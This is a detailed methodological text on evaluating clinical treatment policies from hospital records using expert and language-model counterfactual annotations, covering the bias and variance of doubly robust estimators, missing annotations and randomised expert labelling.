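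### What the protection costs

Biased annotations still affect the reward-model-only estimator's variance. If the reward model fits each action separately, and $\tau^2(s,a)$ is the variance of its prediction, then, leaving out the $(s,a)$ after each symbol,

$$N\,\text{Var}=\text{Var}_s[V(s)]+\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_a\frac{\pi_e^2}{\pi_b}\sigma^2\Big]+\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_a\frac{\pi_e^2}{\pi_b}B^2-\Big(\sum_a\pi_eB\Big)^2\Big]+\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_a\frac{\pi_e^2(1-\pi_b)}{\pi_b}\tau^2\Big].$$

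The first two terms come from the mix of patients and from chance in the real outcomes, and the annotations don't change either of them. The third comes from the model's systematic error and the fourth from its random error. (The theorem as Mandyam and colleagues print it leaves a factor of $\pi_e^2$ out of part of the last term, which can make that term negative. Xiang and colleagues have the correct factor.)

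In the potassium example with 100 records for fitting and 100 for the estimate, the variance per record is about 2.71. Of this, 2.40 comes from chance in the few real 40 mEq outcomes, 0.29 from the annotators' bias and 0.02 from random error in the model. Better annotations could remove only the last two.

The next table compares the RMSE of three ways to use annotations in this example, assuming that the analyst has an equal number of additional records for fitting the reward model and that annotations are independent yes-or-no answers.

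| Where the annotations go | 100 records, accurate | 100 records, 0.2 too high | 1,000 records, accurate | 1,000 records, 0.2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary doubly robust) | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Reward model only | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.049 | 0.052 |
| Weighted correction, equal weights | 0.049 | 0.185 | 0.015 | 0.180 |

Putting the annotations in the correction makes the estimate depend heavily on whether the annotators are right. If they are, 100 records give the accuracy that would otherwise take 1,000, but wrong annotations can cause a large error that more records hardly reduce. Putting the annotations in the reward model avoids that error but also gives up nearly all the gain, and here it makes little difference whether the hospital collects annotations.

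Annotations in the reward model help more when the records are spread thinly over many kinds of patient. Suppose the fitting data contain only one real 40 mEq outcome and nine records of other doses for each kind. With 100 records for the estimate, the ordinary doubly robust estimator has an RMSE of about 0.21, because each prediction is based on a single patient. Adding nine annotations per kind reduces the RMSE to about 0.17, even if the annotations are 0.2 too high on average.

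### When nobody has taken the action

The proof divides by $\pi_b(a\mid s)$, so it fails for any action that staff never take. No record of that action exists to correct the model's prediction. With $\mathcal U(s)$ as the set of untried actions in situation $s$, the average correction covers only the others:

$$\sum_{a\notin\,\mathcal U(s)}\pi_e(a\mid s)\big[\bar R(s,a)-\hat R^+(s,a)\big].$$

Adding the model's prediction for all actions and subtracting the true value leaves

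$$\text{bias}=\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_{a\in\,\mathcal U(s)}\pi_e(a\mid s)\big(\hat R^+(s,a)-\bar R(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The model's error on each untried action enters the estimate uncorrected, multiplied by how often the new policy would take that action. If annotations are the model's only evidence about the action, this error is the annotation bias, $\varepsilon(s,a)$.

Suppose the hospital has never given 40 mEq. The reward model then predicts the clinicians' value of 0.80 for that dose. A rule that always gives 40 mEq matches none of the records, so all the weights are zero and so is the correction. The estimate is 0.80 when the true value is 0.60, however many records the hospital has. If the rule gave 40 mEq to only half of the patients, the estimate would be too high by 0.10.

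The reweighting estimator has exactly the same bias here, since $\delta=1$ for an untried action. Moving the annotations to another part of the formula can't help, because they are the only evidence of what the dose would do. So the reward-model-only estimator protects against biased annotations where real outcomes are available, but not for the untried actions that gave the hospital its strongest reason to ask clinicians. Mandyam and colleagues state coverage as a condition of their theorem and list reducing the reliance on it as future work.

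A very small positive probability satisfies the theorem's condition but gives little protection. Suppose staff give 40 mEq to one patient in 1,000, and the hospital has 100 records for the estimate. There is a 90% chance that none of the records is for a 40 mEq dose, and the estimate is then 0.80. If there is exactly one, its weight is 1,000, so a success raises the estimate to 2.8 and a failure lowers it to −7.2. The estimate averages 0.60 over many sets of records, but a hospital has only one set, and its estimate would most likely contain the clinicians' error uncorrected.

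### When the action probabilities are estimates

The proof also assumes that the analyst knows $\pi_b$, but hospitals usually have to estimate it. With an estimate $\hat\pi_b$ in the weights, the same calculation gives

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)\Big(1-\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}\Big)\big(\hat R^+(s,a)-\bar R(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Each action's bias is a product of two errors, one in the probability and one in the reward model. The estimator is called "doubly robust" because the bias is zero if either error is zero. More real data can make an ordinary reward model's error small, but if the model also uses biased annotations, its error stays large unless real rewards greatly outnumber them, so the estimate depends on accurate probabilities.

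In the potassium example, the model's prediction for 40 mEq is 0.78 and staff really give that dose to 10% of patients. The result depends on what the analyst believes about the 10%:

| Estimated share given 40 mEq | Weight on each 40 mEq record | Average estimate (truth: 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.69 |

Using half the true probability doubles the correction, so the error is as large as the reweighting estimator's but in the opposite direction. The equal-weight version of the reweighting estimator would still give 0.78 in every row, because it doesn't use the behaviour policy. So each method is sensitive to a different mistake, and a hospital will often be unsure about both its annotators and its doctors' habits.

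Fitted probabilities can also hide a lack of coverage. A standard logistic regression, for example, gives every dose a positive probability, including one that no patient has received. The software can then calculate a weight for every action, so the coverage condition appears to hold. But the true $\pi_b$ is zero, so the factor in the first brackets of the formula is 1 and the model's whole error enters the estimate.

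Mandyam and colleagues use "doubly robust" in an unusual sense. They aim for robustness to errors in the annotations and the reward model, and assume that the action probabilities are fairly accurate. As they added larger errors to these probabilities in their two-situation problem, the reward-model-only estimator became more biased.

### Tests with controlled errors

Mandyam and colleagues repeated each simulated test on 50 to 100 sets of data, and used separate data to fit the reward model.

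HeartSteps, the simulator of walking messages mentioned in the previous section, uses the square root of the day's step count as its reward. For someone who would walk 6,400 steps, an annotation bias of 10 raises the annotated reward from 80 to 90, which corresponds to 8,100 steps. The other main test is a one-step version of the sepsis simulator described earlier, whose actions are the eight combinations of antibiotics, blood-pressure drugs and mechanical ventilation. It had 700 records, each with seven untaken actions, but only 700 annotations.

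The researchers also ran each test with a reward model that could not fit the true rewards. In HeartSteps the model left out the effect of the message, and in the sepsis simulator it used the least relevant features. The last column gives the range of the colour scale on the RMSE charts for these tests.

| Simulator | Records | Actions | Annotation bias | RMSE scale, wrong reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
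| Two situations | 100 | 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 0.30 |
| HeartSteps | 200 | 2 | −10 to 10 | 1 to 6 |
| Sepsis, one step | 700 | 8 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

When the reward model was misspecified, the estimator that used annotations only in the reward model had the lowest RMSE or close to it in all three simulators. Among the methods that used annotations, it was the least affected by their bias. Methods that relied on the reward model without correction did badly, as expected. In the notes to their published code, Mandyam and colleagues say their main result is that imperfect annotations are most useful in the reward model when that model is misspecified.

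The error sizes fit the theory. In HeartSteps, every record had an annotation for the untaken action, and the researchers averaged over nine pairs of policies. With equal weights, the bias formula predicts that estimators with annotations in the correction will have half the annotation bias on average. A bias of 10 would therefore produce an error of about 5, near the top of the chart's scale.

When the reward model was a good fit, the best methods were the direct method and the ordinary doubly robust estimator, neither of which uses annotations. Mandyam and colleagues still recommend the reward-model-only estimator when nobody knows how good the reward model or the annotations are, which they expect to be the usual case.

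To show that this choice adds little error, they compared it with the best method in the sepsis simulator. They grouped the differences in error into bands, the lowest below 0.06 and the highest starting at 0.12, and judged them small because rewards in the simulator span a range of 5.2. That range makes the differences look too small, because a policy's value is an average and varies much less than individual rewards do. The colour scale for errors in the same simulator with a good reward model goes only to 0.20, so a difference of 0.12 would be a large part of the total error.

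The charts also vary a single bias shared by all annotations, which is an easy case for this estimator. Suppose staff and the new policy both choose each of two actions half the time, so every weight is 1. If the model overrates both actions equally, the correction removes the error exactly in each record. If it overrates one and underrates the other by the same amount, the errors still cancel on average, but the estimate varies more because it depends on which action the staff took. Clinicians who overrate a new drug and underrate an old one would produce this second kind of error.

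### How far the simulations tested coverage

In the two-situation problem and HeartSteps, every policy takes each action at least 10% of the time, so the theorem's coverage condition always holds and no weight exceeds 9.

The sepsis test is more informative. Mandyam and colleagues evaluated one target policy using data from six behaviour policies and averaged the results. Three of the six never take some of the actions that the target policy uses:

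| Behaviour policy | Share of the target policy's choices that it never takes |
|---|---|
| First | 30% |
| Second | 20% |
| Third | 10% |
| Fourth to sixth | 0% |

So the guarantee did not apply to half of the sepsis comparisons, and the estimator still did well on average. But untried actions made up only 10% of the target policy's choices, averaged over all six comparisons. If every annotation were 0.5 too high and the reward model passed on the whole error for untried actions, the bias would be 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 in the first three comparisons and zero in the rest, an average of 0.05.

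An average that small is easy to miss on a chart whose scale runs to 0.5. Under the same assumptions, a policy that chose only untried actions would have a bias of 0.5. The good average result is therefore weak evidence about policies that differ sharply from current practice.

### A test on hospital potassium records

The published version of the paper adds the potassium test introduced in the first section, whose target group is patients with kidney disease. The test uses 652 records from MIMIC-IV, a collection of electronic records from a Boston hospital, and has five possible doses. Some doses, such as 10 mEq, are uncommon in the records but more common in the target group.

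The annotations came from OpenAI's o1, a language model released in 2024. It summarised the parts of a patient's record relevant to potassium, then predicted the patient's potassium level after a different dose. Mandyam and colleagues scored each predicted level the same way as a measured one, with 3.5 to 5 millimoles per litre as the normal range. They found that the model's predictions largely agreed with the measured levels for doses that patients had actually received.

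The reward-model-only estimator had the lowest RMSE at every number of annotations tested. Adding annotations improved its accuracy until it levelled off, and never made it worse.

The reweighting estimator came last with 100 annotations, as the previous section noted, but biased annotations may have had little to do with it. Each of the 652 records had four untaken doses, so 100 annotations covered about 4% of the 2,608 possible. The estimator therefore relied mostly on real outcomes, with uneven weights and no reward model to stabilise its estimates. A method with a reward model could have done better even if all the annotations had been accurate.

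The test also didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers had to estimate both policies from the data and couldn't independently check the probabilities. Comparing patients with and without kidney disease adds its own error, and an estimator with an error in the opposite direction would look more accurate than it was. With only one pair of policies, the researchers couldn't average out such coincidences, as they could in the simulators.

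## What happens when many judgements are missing?

To fill every gap in its records, a hospital needs $(|\mathcal A|-1)\,N\,T$ annotations, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $N$ the number of patients and $T$ the number of decisions per patient. With five possible doses, 1,000 patients and ten decisions per patient, that is 4 × 1,000 × 10 = 40,000 annotations. At 14 minutes each, the pace of the cardiac arrest panel, one specialist would need more than 9,000 hours, or about four and a half years of full-time work. Evaluating another policy would require a new set of annotations. If the policy is a deterministic rule, asking only about the first decision where each patient's recorded dose differs from the rule's would cut the number to at most 1,000, but annotators could then tell from the questions what the rule recommends.

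Most evaluations will therefore lack some annotations. Tang and Wiens note that an annotation can be missing because nobody asked for it or because the annotator declined to give it. Missing annotations can leave some actions with no evidence, make the estimate noisier, and bias it if annotators skip some kinds of case more often than others.

### Actions with no evidence

The reweighting estimator splits each record's weight between the real outcome and the annotations. If an action has neither a record nor an annotation in a given situation, the estimator counts that action as earning zero. How often this happens depends on how many records share a situation.

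Suppose a hospital has never given 40 mEq of potassium, and a new rule would give it to every patient. The dose would bring 80% of patients into range. Clinicians know this, and they annotate a random 10% of the records. One annotation is enough to cover a kind of patient, but if each kind has $n$ records, the chance that none of them is annotated is $0.9^n$. A kind with no annotation adds zero to the estimate, so the estimate averages $0.8\times(1-0.9^n)$.

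| Records per kind of patient | Chance of no annotation | Average estimate (truth: 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.33 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.80 |

As the analyst describes patients in more detail, fewer records fit each description and the estimator defaults to zero more often. A coarser description reduces this problem but may group together patients with very different prospects.

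Missing annotations can also hide annotators' mistakes. If 40 mEq works for 60% of patients, clinicians say 80%, and a quarter of the patients are of kinds with no annotations, the estimate is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. This is correct only because the two errors happen to cancel. Collecting the missing annotations would raise the estimate to 0.8.

### Why partial annotation can add noise

When some annotations are missing, the weights differ from record to record. This adds variance, sometimes enough to make the estimate noisier than it would be with no annotations.

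In the following example, all patients are alike. Staff give 20 mEq to 90% of them and 40 mEq to the rest, while a new rule would give 20 mEq to 95%. The 20 mEq dose works for 60% of patients and the 40 mEq dose for 80%. Annotations are right on average and vary as much as real outcomes. Where there is an annotation, the analyst splits the weight equally between it and the observed outcome. The importance ratios use the weights expected at each annotation rate.

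| Share of records with an annotation | Variance per record |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.250 |
| 50% | 0.294 |
| 90% | 0.256 |
| 100% | 0.217 |

Annotating even 90% of the records gives slightly worse estimates than annotating none. When half the records have annotations, the importance ratio for 20 mEq is 1.36. A real 20 mEq outcome gets a weight of 1.36 if its record has no annotation and 0.68 if it does, although both outcomes are equally informative. The estimate therefore depends on which records the annotators happened to annotate.

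This example is unfavourable to annotation because the two rules are so similar. In Tang and Wiens's one-step simulations, variance generally fell as the number of annotations rose.

### When annotators choose what to answer

So far the gaps have been random, but annotators may skip the cases they find hard, and those may also be the cases where the treatment would fail.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, clinicians are asked whether another dose would have worked. Half the cases are easy, and the dose would have worked in 80% of them. The other half are hard, and it would have worked in 20%. The clinicians are always right when they answer, but they answer 90% of the easy cases and only 30% of the hard ones.

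| Cases | Number | Would succeed | Answered | Successes among the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 45 | 36 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 60 | 39 |

The success rate among the answers is 39/60, or 65%, but the true rate is 50%. The analyst can correct this by weighting each answer by the inverse of the answer rate for its group. Each easy answer then stands for 1/0.9 cases and each hard answer for 1/0.3:

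$$\frac{1}{100}\left(\frac{36}{0.9}+\frac{3}{0.3}\right)=\frac{40+10}{100}=0.5.$$

The reweighting estimator makes this correction automatically if the records show which cases are easy, because it divides by the average weight on each action within each situation. If staff have never given the annotated dose, and the analyst splits the weight equally wherever there is an answer, that dose gets an average weight of 0.45 in easy cases and 0.15 in hard ones. For a rule that always gives this dose, each answer counts for 0.5/0.45 = 1/0.9 in easy cases and 0.5/0.15 = 1/0.3 in hard ones.

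The correction fails if the records don't show what made a case hard. For example, the clinicians may remember how frail some patients looked, but nobody wrote it down. The analyst then sees one group of 100 cases with an answer rate of 60%, and gives every answer the same weight, 1/0.6, so the estimate stays at 65%. With 39 successes, 21 failures and 40 blanks, the true rate could be anywhere from 39%, if all the blanks are failures, to 79%, if they are all successes. The analyst can't use the 60 answers to narrow this range without an assumption about the other 40.

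Annotators might also skip a question because of what their answer would be. Doctors may be reluctant to write that a colleague's patient would have died under the proposed treatment. If half of the true answers are favourable, and annotators give 90% of those but only 30% of the unfavourable ones, 75% of the recorded answers will be favourable. The overall answer rate is again 60%. It could be 60% for every age group and every level of illness, so comparing answer rates across these groups would not reveal the bias.

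Statisticians call missing data ignorable if, among cases with the same recorded information, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. Otherwise the missingness is nonignorable. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) proves that standard estimates of policy value remain valid when missingness is ignorable but become biased when it is nonignorable. It also proposes an inverse-probability estimator that approaches the true value as the data grow, even with nonignorable missingness, and applies it to simulated data and intensive-care records. Such a method needs some assumption about how the chance that a value is missing depends on that value. The available data can't fully test this assumption, because the test would require the missing values.

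Some people decline to make these judgements, as 41% of the specialists did in the proton-beam survey described earlier. It would be risky to assume that they agreed with the colleagues who felt able to give a number.

### Filling the gaps with a model

Tang and Wiens suggest fitting a model to the available annotations and using its predictions to fill in the missing ones. When situations fall into a limited number of categories, the model is just an average. If three clinicians have judged 40 mEq in one situation, the analyst fills in the average of their answers wherever a record of that situation lacks a judgement of that dose. Every record then has a full set of values, so the analyst can use equal weights.

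Filling the gaps spreads the existing evidence evenly over the records, which removes much of the extra noise from uneven weights but adds no new evidence. In the earlier example with half the records annotated, it reduces the variance per record from 0.294 to about 0.24, slightly below the variance without annotations.

Filling in missing annotations from existing ones also copies their errors. Suppose ten records share a situation and only one has an annotation. If that annotation is too high by 1, all ten values will be too high by 1. The average of ten independent annotations, each with a typical error of 1, would typically be off by only about 0.32. Tang and Wiens describe this as bias in the model caused by noisy annotations, and accept it in return for lower variance. A hospital has only one set of annotations, so it can't rely on the error averaging out over many fresh sets.

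When there are several decisions in a row, their method can also introduce a more persistent bias, because it averages annotations for the same patient state across steps even though less future reward remains at later steps. In their sepsis simulator, which stops after 20 steps, a patient at step 19 has less time to earn the reward for going home than one in the same state at step 2.

Filling in missing judgements doesn't fully solve the problems of actions with no evidence and selective answers. Tang and Wiens fill in a missing value only if someone has annotated the same action in the same situation, so actions with no evidence still count as zero. A more flexible model could estimate these values from similar situations, but it might extrapolate badly. Selective answers can also bias the filled values. If the records distinguish easy cases from hard ones, the model fills the gaps with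 0.8 and 0.2 and recovers the true rate of 50%. If they don't, it fills every gap with 0.65.

In Tang and Wiens's test on 1,000 simulated episodes of sepsis, the RMSE of the estimates fell steadily as more annotations were added, from 0.113 with none to 0.013 with all of them. When some annotations were missing, filling in the missing ones reduced the error further and kept the estimates fairly close to the fully annotated result, even when a large share was missing.

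Random error in the annotations mattered much more when there were few of them. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of up to 1, which is large when rewards range from −1 to 1. This noise did little harm when every annotation was available. But when only 10% were available and the missing ones were not filled in, enough noise made the estimate worse than one that used no annotations.

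A rough calculation shows why. The policies in this test were deterministic, so with full annotation the estimator uses at most one annotation for each of the 1,000 episodes. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds an error of at most about $1/\sqrt{1000}=0.03$. If only a tenth of the annotations are available, about 100 must represent all 1,000, and the error can reach $1/\sqrt{100}=0.10$. That is nearly as large as the total error without annotations.

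Filling in missing annotations helped at both noise levels that Tang and Wiens compared, 0.2 and 1.0, though the results were less accurate at 1.0. They varied how many annotations were missing but not why, so the good results don't cover experts who avoid hard cases.

### Choosing the gaps at random

If a hospital randomly selects which questions to ask, with known probabilities, the judgements missing because it didn't ask are ignorable by design. It can't always control who declines to answer the questions it does ask. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues, 2026) uses random selection for a related problem, in which the outcomes really happened but have to be extracted from written notes.

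The researchers worked with a charity whose outreach workers visit homeless people on the street and write a casenote after each encounter. The charity wanted to know whether more frequent visits would help clients get housing. The casenotes describe what happened to each client, but there are about 40,000 notes, too many for experts to read. A language model can label them all cheaply, but it makes mistakes.

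Chae and colleagues measured those mistakes by having trained people code 677 notes from 2019, drawn at random within groups. They compared these codes with labels from Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight language model, before and after training it on experts' labels.

| Progress recorded in the note | Share of notes, human coding | Error before training (percentage points) | Error after training (percentage points) |
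|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | +6.7 | −0.9 |
| Conversation | 43.1% | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| Plans and paperwork | 8.2% | −1.3 | +2.4 |
| Milestones | 4.6% | −3.6 | 0.0 |

Before further training, the model classified only about 1% of notes as milestones, such as completing an appointment or finding a new place to live, when the true share was nearly 5%. Chae and colleagues suggest this is because the notes reflect the charity's own way of assessing progress, which wouldn't have been in the model's original training data. An evaluation that relied on these labels alone would miss most of the outcomes the charity cares about.

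Their estimator starts from the cheap predictions and uses experts' labels to correct them. For a single decision, with $b_i$ as the cheap prediction of the outcome $r_i$, it is

$$\hat v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\hat R(s_i,\pi_e)+\rho_i\big(b_i-\hat R(s_i,a_i)\big)+\frac{C_i}{\lambda_i}\,\rho_i\,(r_i-b_i)\Big].$$

The first two terms are the ordinary doubly robust estimator, with the predicted outcome in place of the real one. In the last term, $C_i$ is 1 if an expert labels record $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the lottery selects it. If the lottery selects a tenth of the notes, each error the experts find counts ten times.

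On average, $C_i/\lambda_i$ equals 1 for every record, so the last term adds $\rho_i(r_i-b_i)$ and the model's prediction cancels out, however bad it is. For example, if the model finds milestones in 1.0% of notes and the true share is 4.6%, the corrections average +3.6 percentage points. A better prediction reduces the variance because the random weight $C_i/\lambda_i$ then multiplies smaller errors.

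The doubly robust estimator uses real outcomes to correct its reward model in the same way, but it divides by the probability that a doctor chose a given dose, which hospitals usually have to estimate. The labelling probabilities don't need to be estimated, because the researchers set them.

### Which records are worth an expert's time?

The lottery can give each record $i$ a different probability $\lambda_i$ of being selected. It adds the average of $\sigma_i^2/\lambda_i$ to the variance, where $\sigma_i$ is the typical size of the correction for record $i$. For a fixed number of labels, this average is lowest when $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $\sigma_i$, as long as no probability exceeds 1.

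Suppose half the notes imply a 50% chance that the client found housing, and the other half imply a 4% chance. The standard deviations of these yes-or-no outcomes are 0.5 and about 0.2. If experts can label 35% of the notes, they should label half of the first group and a fifth of the second. This gives a variance of 0.35, compared with 0.41 if every note has the same chance of being labelled. To reach 0.35 with equal chances, the experts would have to label 41% of the notes.

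The correction also contains the importance weight, so it is more useful to label records with larger weights. A note that is very hard to predict may not be worth labelling often if the new policy would rarely produce a case like it.

No record can have a zero probability of expert review, even if the prediction looks certain. The untrained model tended to miss milestones, and if it confidently labels notes that contain them as "no progress", only an expert who reads some of those notes can discover the mistake. A very low probability is also risky, because a single error found in a record with a 1 in 1,000 chance of review would count 1,000 times.

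The best labelling probabilities depend on how far off the predictions are, which nobody knows at the start. Chae and colleagues therefore label a first batch at random, use it to estimate the uncertainty, and then set the probabilities for the remaining records. *Optimal Causal Annotations* (2025) uses the same two-batch plan for one-step decisions, where researchers estimate the effect of a treatment from text or images.

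### Results from the casenotes

The main study covered 775 clients whom the charity had followed regularly for two years. Chae and colleagues divided the first year into two six-month stages and sorted clients in each stage into fifths by how often outreach workers contacted or tried to contact them. The target policy moves each client up to the next fifth. In the first stage, for example, a client with 11–21 contacts would move to the group with 22–52.

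Using all the labels, they estimated that the policy would raise the share of clients whose housing improved in the second year from 22.5% to 27.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23.0% to 32.8%. This assumes that the recorded information accounts for why some clients received more visits than others. If workers visited some clients more often because those clients seemed ready to move, part of the apparent benefit would come from which clients they chose to visit, and more careful labelling would not remove it.

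The researchers then hid labels and compared their optimised lottery with one that gave every record the same chance of being labelled. When experts could label 30–50% of the records, the optimised lottery needed 26–31% fewer labels to produce an equally narrow confidence interval for housing placement. For progress towards a housing application, it needed 25–28% fewer labels when experts could label 30–60% of the records.

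Choosing records by uncertainty alone, without considering the new policy, achieved little of this improvement. Being able to label only a client's first stage made little difference on the real data, so the simpler plan of labelling whole client histories may be good enough.

These comparisons measure how close each method came to the estimate from all the labels, since nobody knows the policy's true value. Even the full set of labels was incomplete. In each stage, a client's score was the highest level of progress in any note, but the researchers checked mainly the notes the trained model had rated highest, so they could have missed a milestone in a note it had rated low. The true value was known in a simulator fitted to the same clients. There, the optimised lottery reduced the RMSE for housing placement by 12–38%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 91–92% of the time.

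The method also worked on votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Chae and colleagues estimated how often users would find at least one answer acceptable if the site showed three categories of model pairs equally often. When 30–50% of the votes could be used, the optimised lottery needed 37–48% fewer votes than a uniform one.

### Applying the lottery to counterfactual questions

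A hospital could use the same lottery to choose which of its 40,000 questions to ask. Knowing each question's chance of being chosen would also help with actions that would otherwise count as zero. In the first example, where clinicians annotated 10% of the records, the analyst could give each annotation a weight of 10, whether its kind of patient had five records or fifty. The estimate would then average 0.80 in every row of that table, though it would be noisy with so few answers.

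The clinicians would have to answer every question the lottery selected. If they declined the hard ones, the probability of getting an answer would no longer be the one the hospital had set, and the selection bias would return.

Even if clinicians answer every question they are asked, choosing the questions at random can't correct their mistaken beliefs. The estimate approaches the one the hospital would have got by asking clinicians everything, including any error they share. Chae and colleagues assume that an expert's label reveals the true outcome, or at least that the errors average out to zero. The charity's experts read notes about events that had happened, so a second reader could check a doubtful label against the note. A clinician asked what would have happened if a patient who received 20 mEq had received 40 has no such record to read.

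## Can language models replace the human annotators?

Researchers turned to language models mainly because experts' time is expensive, and a specialist could take years to fill every gap in a hospital's records. In an experiment on school mathematics, Xiang and colleagues used four models and paid between $0.48 and $37.26 for 20,000 predictions from each. Most tests of annotation-based evaluation on real records, including the *CANDOR* potassium test, have therefore used annotations from models. The most detailed of these tests is in *APRIL*, a 2025 paper by Mandyam and colleagues.

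### How a model produces an annotation

*APRIL* uses a language model to predict a laboratory value and a formula to score it:

1. The analyst summarises the patient's last four hours in hospital, including the reason for admission, other illnesses, vital signs, drugs and latest potassium level.
2. The analyst adds a passage from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, on which of these details matter most for predicting the result.
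3. The prompt names a dose that the patient did not receive and asks for the potassium level three hours after the infusion ends. The model returns one number and a justification.
4. A fixed formula turns that number into a reward between 0 and 1.

If $d(x)$ is how far a reading $x$ lies outside the normal range, and zero inside it, the reward is

$$R(x)=\exp\left[-\frac12\left(\frac{d(x)}{2.5}\right)^2\right].$$

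Researchers can compare the model's predictions with real measurements, and the model never has to rate how good an outcome is. The prompt also leaves out what happened after the real dose, so the outcome can't bias the model's predictions the way it biased the doctors' judgements in the hindsight experiments.

Mandyam and colleagues tried this on hospital patients outside intensive care in MIMIC-IV. They used data from 1,622 patients who received potassium (possible doses of 0, 10, 20 and 40 mEq) and 1,187 who received concentrated saline to raise their sodium (six possible doses from 0 to 500 mEq).

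### Accuracy on doses that patients received

The researchers first asked five models to predict the result of the dose each patient actually received. They sorted the readings into bands and calculated a weighted F1 score, which combines how often a model is right when it predicts a band with the share of patients in that band it identifies. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the scores for patients on low doses, and the scores for the other groups were similar.

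| Model | Potassium | Sodium |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.878 | 0.772 |
| o3-mini | 0.876 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.791 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.879 | 0.780 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.885 | 0.804 |

Mandyam and colleagues conclude that the models predict these values with clinically meaningful accuracy. The scores are hard to interpret, though, because the bands are wide and the paper doesn't compare the models with a simple guess. For example, one potassium band runs from 3.2 to 5. If 90% of patients fell in it, always guessing that band would score 0.85.

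The sodium bands also fit the reward formula badly. Readings of 120 and 134 fall in the same band, so a model that predicted one when the true value was the other would count as correct. But the formula gives 134 a reward of 0.92 and 120 a reward of almost zero.

### Effect on the estimates

As in the *CANDOR* potassium test, Mandyam and colleagues used one group's records to evaluate the dosing of another group, and treated the second group's average reward as the true value of that dosing. They did this for three pairs of groups.

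| Records from | Policy to evaluate | Difference in dosing | Effect of annotations on RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Dosing of men | Very small | Already near zero, with no clear gain from some models |
| Patients without kidney disease (potassium) or cirrhosis (sodium) | Dosing of patients with it | Larger | Usually lower |
| Patients on low doses | Dosing of patients on high doses | Largest | Up to 83% lower for potassium and 49% for sodium |

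The annotations helped most where the records contained the least information about the new policy, which is where a hospital would want them. The researchers used the direct method, fitting a linear reward model to real rewards and annotations together. They chose it because they had to estimate both policies' probabilities and didn't trust importance weights based on those estimates. As a result, they couldn't use weighted real outcomes to correct the annotations' errors.

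The 83% reduction is weaker evidence of the model's medical skill than it looks. The potassium reward formula is so flat that even a dangerously high reading of 6.5 gets a reward of 0.73. An annotator who answered "4.0" for every patient and every dose would be within 0.02 of the right reward for anyone whose true reading fell between 3.0 and 5.0. Without annotations, a linear model fitted to low doses has to extrapolate to high ones, and almost any annotated reward near 1 might have prevented a large error there. The sodium result is more convincing because that formula is steep and gives a reward of only 0.14 to a reading 5 units outside the normal range.

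The patients on high doses are also an imperfect standard. Doctors presumably gave larger doses to patients with lower potassium, so those patients' outcomes don't show what a high dose would have done to other patients. The reward model can't adjust for this directly, since its 15 patient features include creatinine, a measure of kidney function, but not potassium level.

A model's accuracy on real doses was a poor guide to how useful its annotations were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted potassium best, but o1's annotations gave the most accurate estimates. For sodium, o3-mini had the lowest F1 score in all three groups, yet its annotations were among the best. A hospital that chose its annotator by F1 score would therefore not have chosen the model with the lowest final error, although the differences between models are small enough that some of this mismatch could be chance.

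### When to stop adding annotations

The gains levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. Mandyam and colleagues suggest predicting this point from the entropy of the doses in the combined data,

$$H(A)=-\sum_a \hat p(a)\ln\hat p(a),$$

where $\hat p(a)$ is the share of records and annotations that concern dose $a$. Entropy is highest when every dose is equally common, at $\ln|\mathcal A|$, or 1.39 for four doses. When it gets close to that maximum, the analyst stops.

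Suppose a hospital has 50 records of 10 mEq and 50 of 20 mEq, so the entropy of the doses is 0.69. Adding 50 annotations for 0 mEq and 50 for 40 mEq raises it to 1.39, and further annotations can't raise it.

The measure is easy to calculate because it needs no outcomes, but without outcomes it can't detect wrong annotations. Its value would be the same if every annotation were 0.5 too high. It also doesn't depend on which patients the annotations cover, so all 50 annotations for 40 mEq could concern mild cases without changing it.

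Entropy also doesn't take the new policy into account. If a new rule always gives 40 mEq, the hospital might sensibly request annotations only for that dose. Entropy would then peak at 1.10 after 50 annotations and fall to 0.87 after 200, even though every annotation concerned the only dose that mattered. Entropy is therefore a reasonable sign that the doses are evenly covered, but the error can also level off because only the annotators' shared bias is left.

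### Does accuracy carry over to doses that doctors avoided?

The case for model annotators rests on the inference that if a model accurately predicts the results of the doses doctors gave, it should also accurately predict the results of other doses. This inference can fail. Suppose each 10 mEq of potassium raises a patient's level by 0.1. Doctors give 40 mEq to patients at 3.4 and 20 mEq to patients at 3.6, so everyone ends up at 3.8. A model that ignores the dose and always predicts 3.8 is right about every patient in the records. With no potassium, the first group would have stayed at 3.4, below the normal range, but the model would still predict 3.8.

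Real doctors also match doses to patients, so recorded outcomes vary less than the doses' effects would suggest. The gap is especially wide in the low-dose group, because *APRIL* measured accuracy on low doses and then relied on the annotations for high ones.

Predicting death after cardiac arrest raises a similar problem. The review *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted death in hospital after cardiac arrest with an AUROC of 0.85. But Elmer and colleagues' registry shows that many such patients die after doctors withdraw life support. A model can therefore score well partly by predicting when doctors will stop treatment, which doesn't show who would have woken if treatment had continued.

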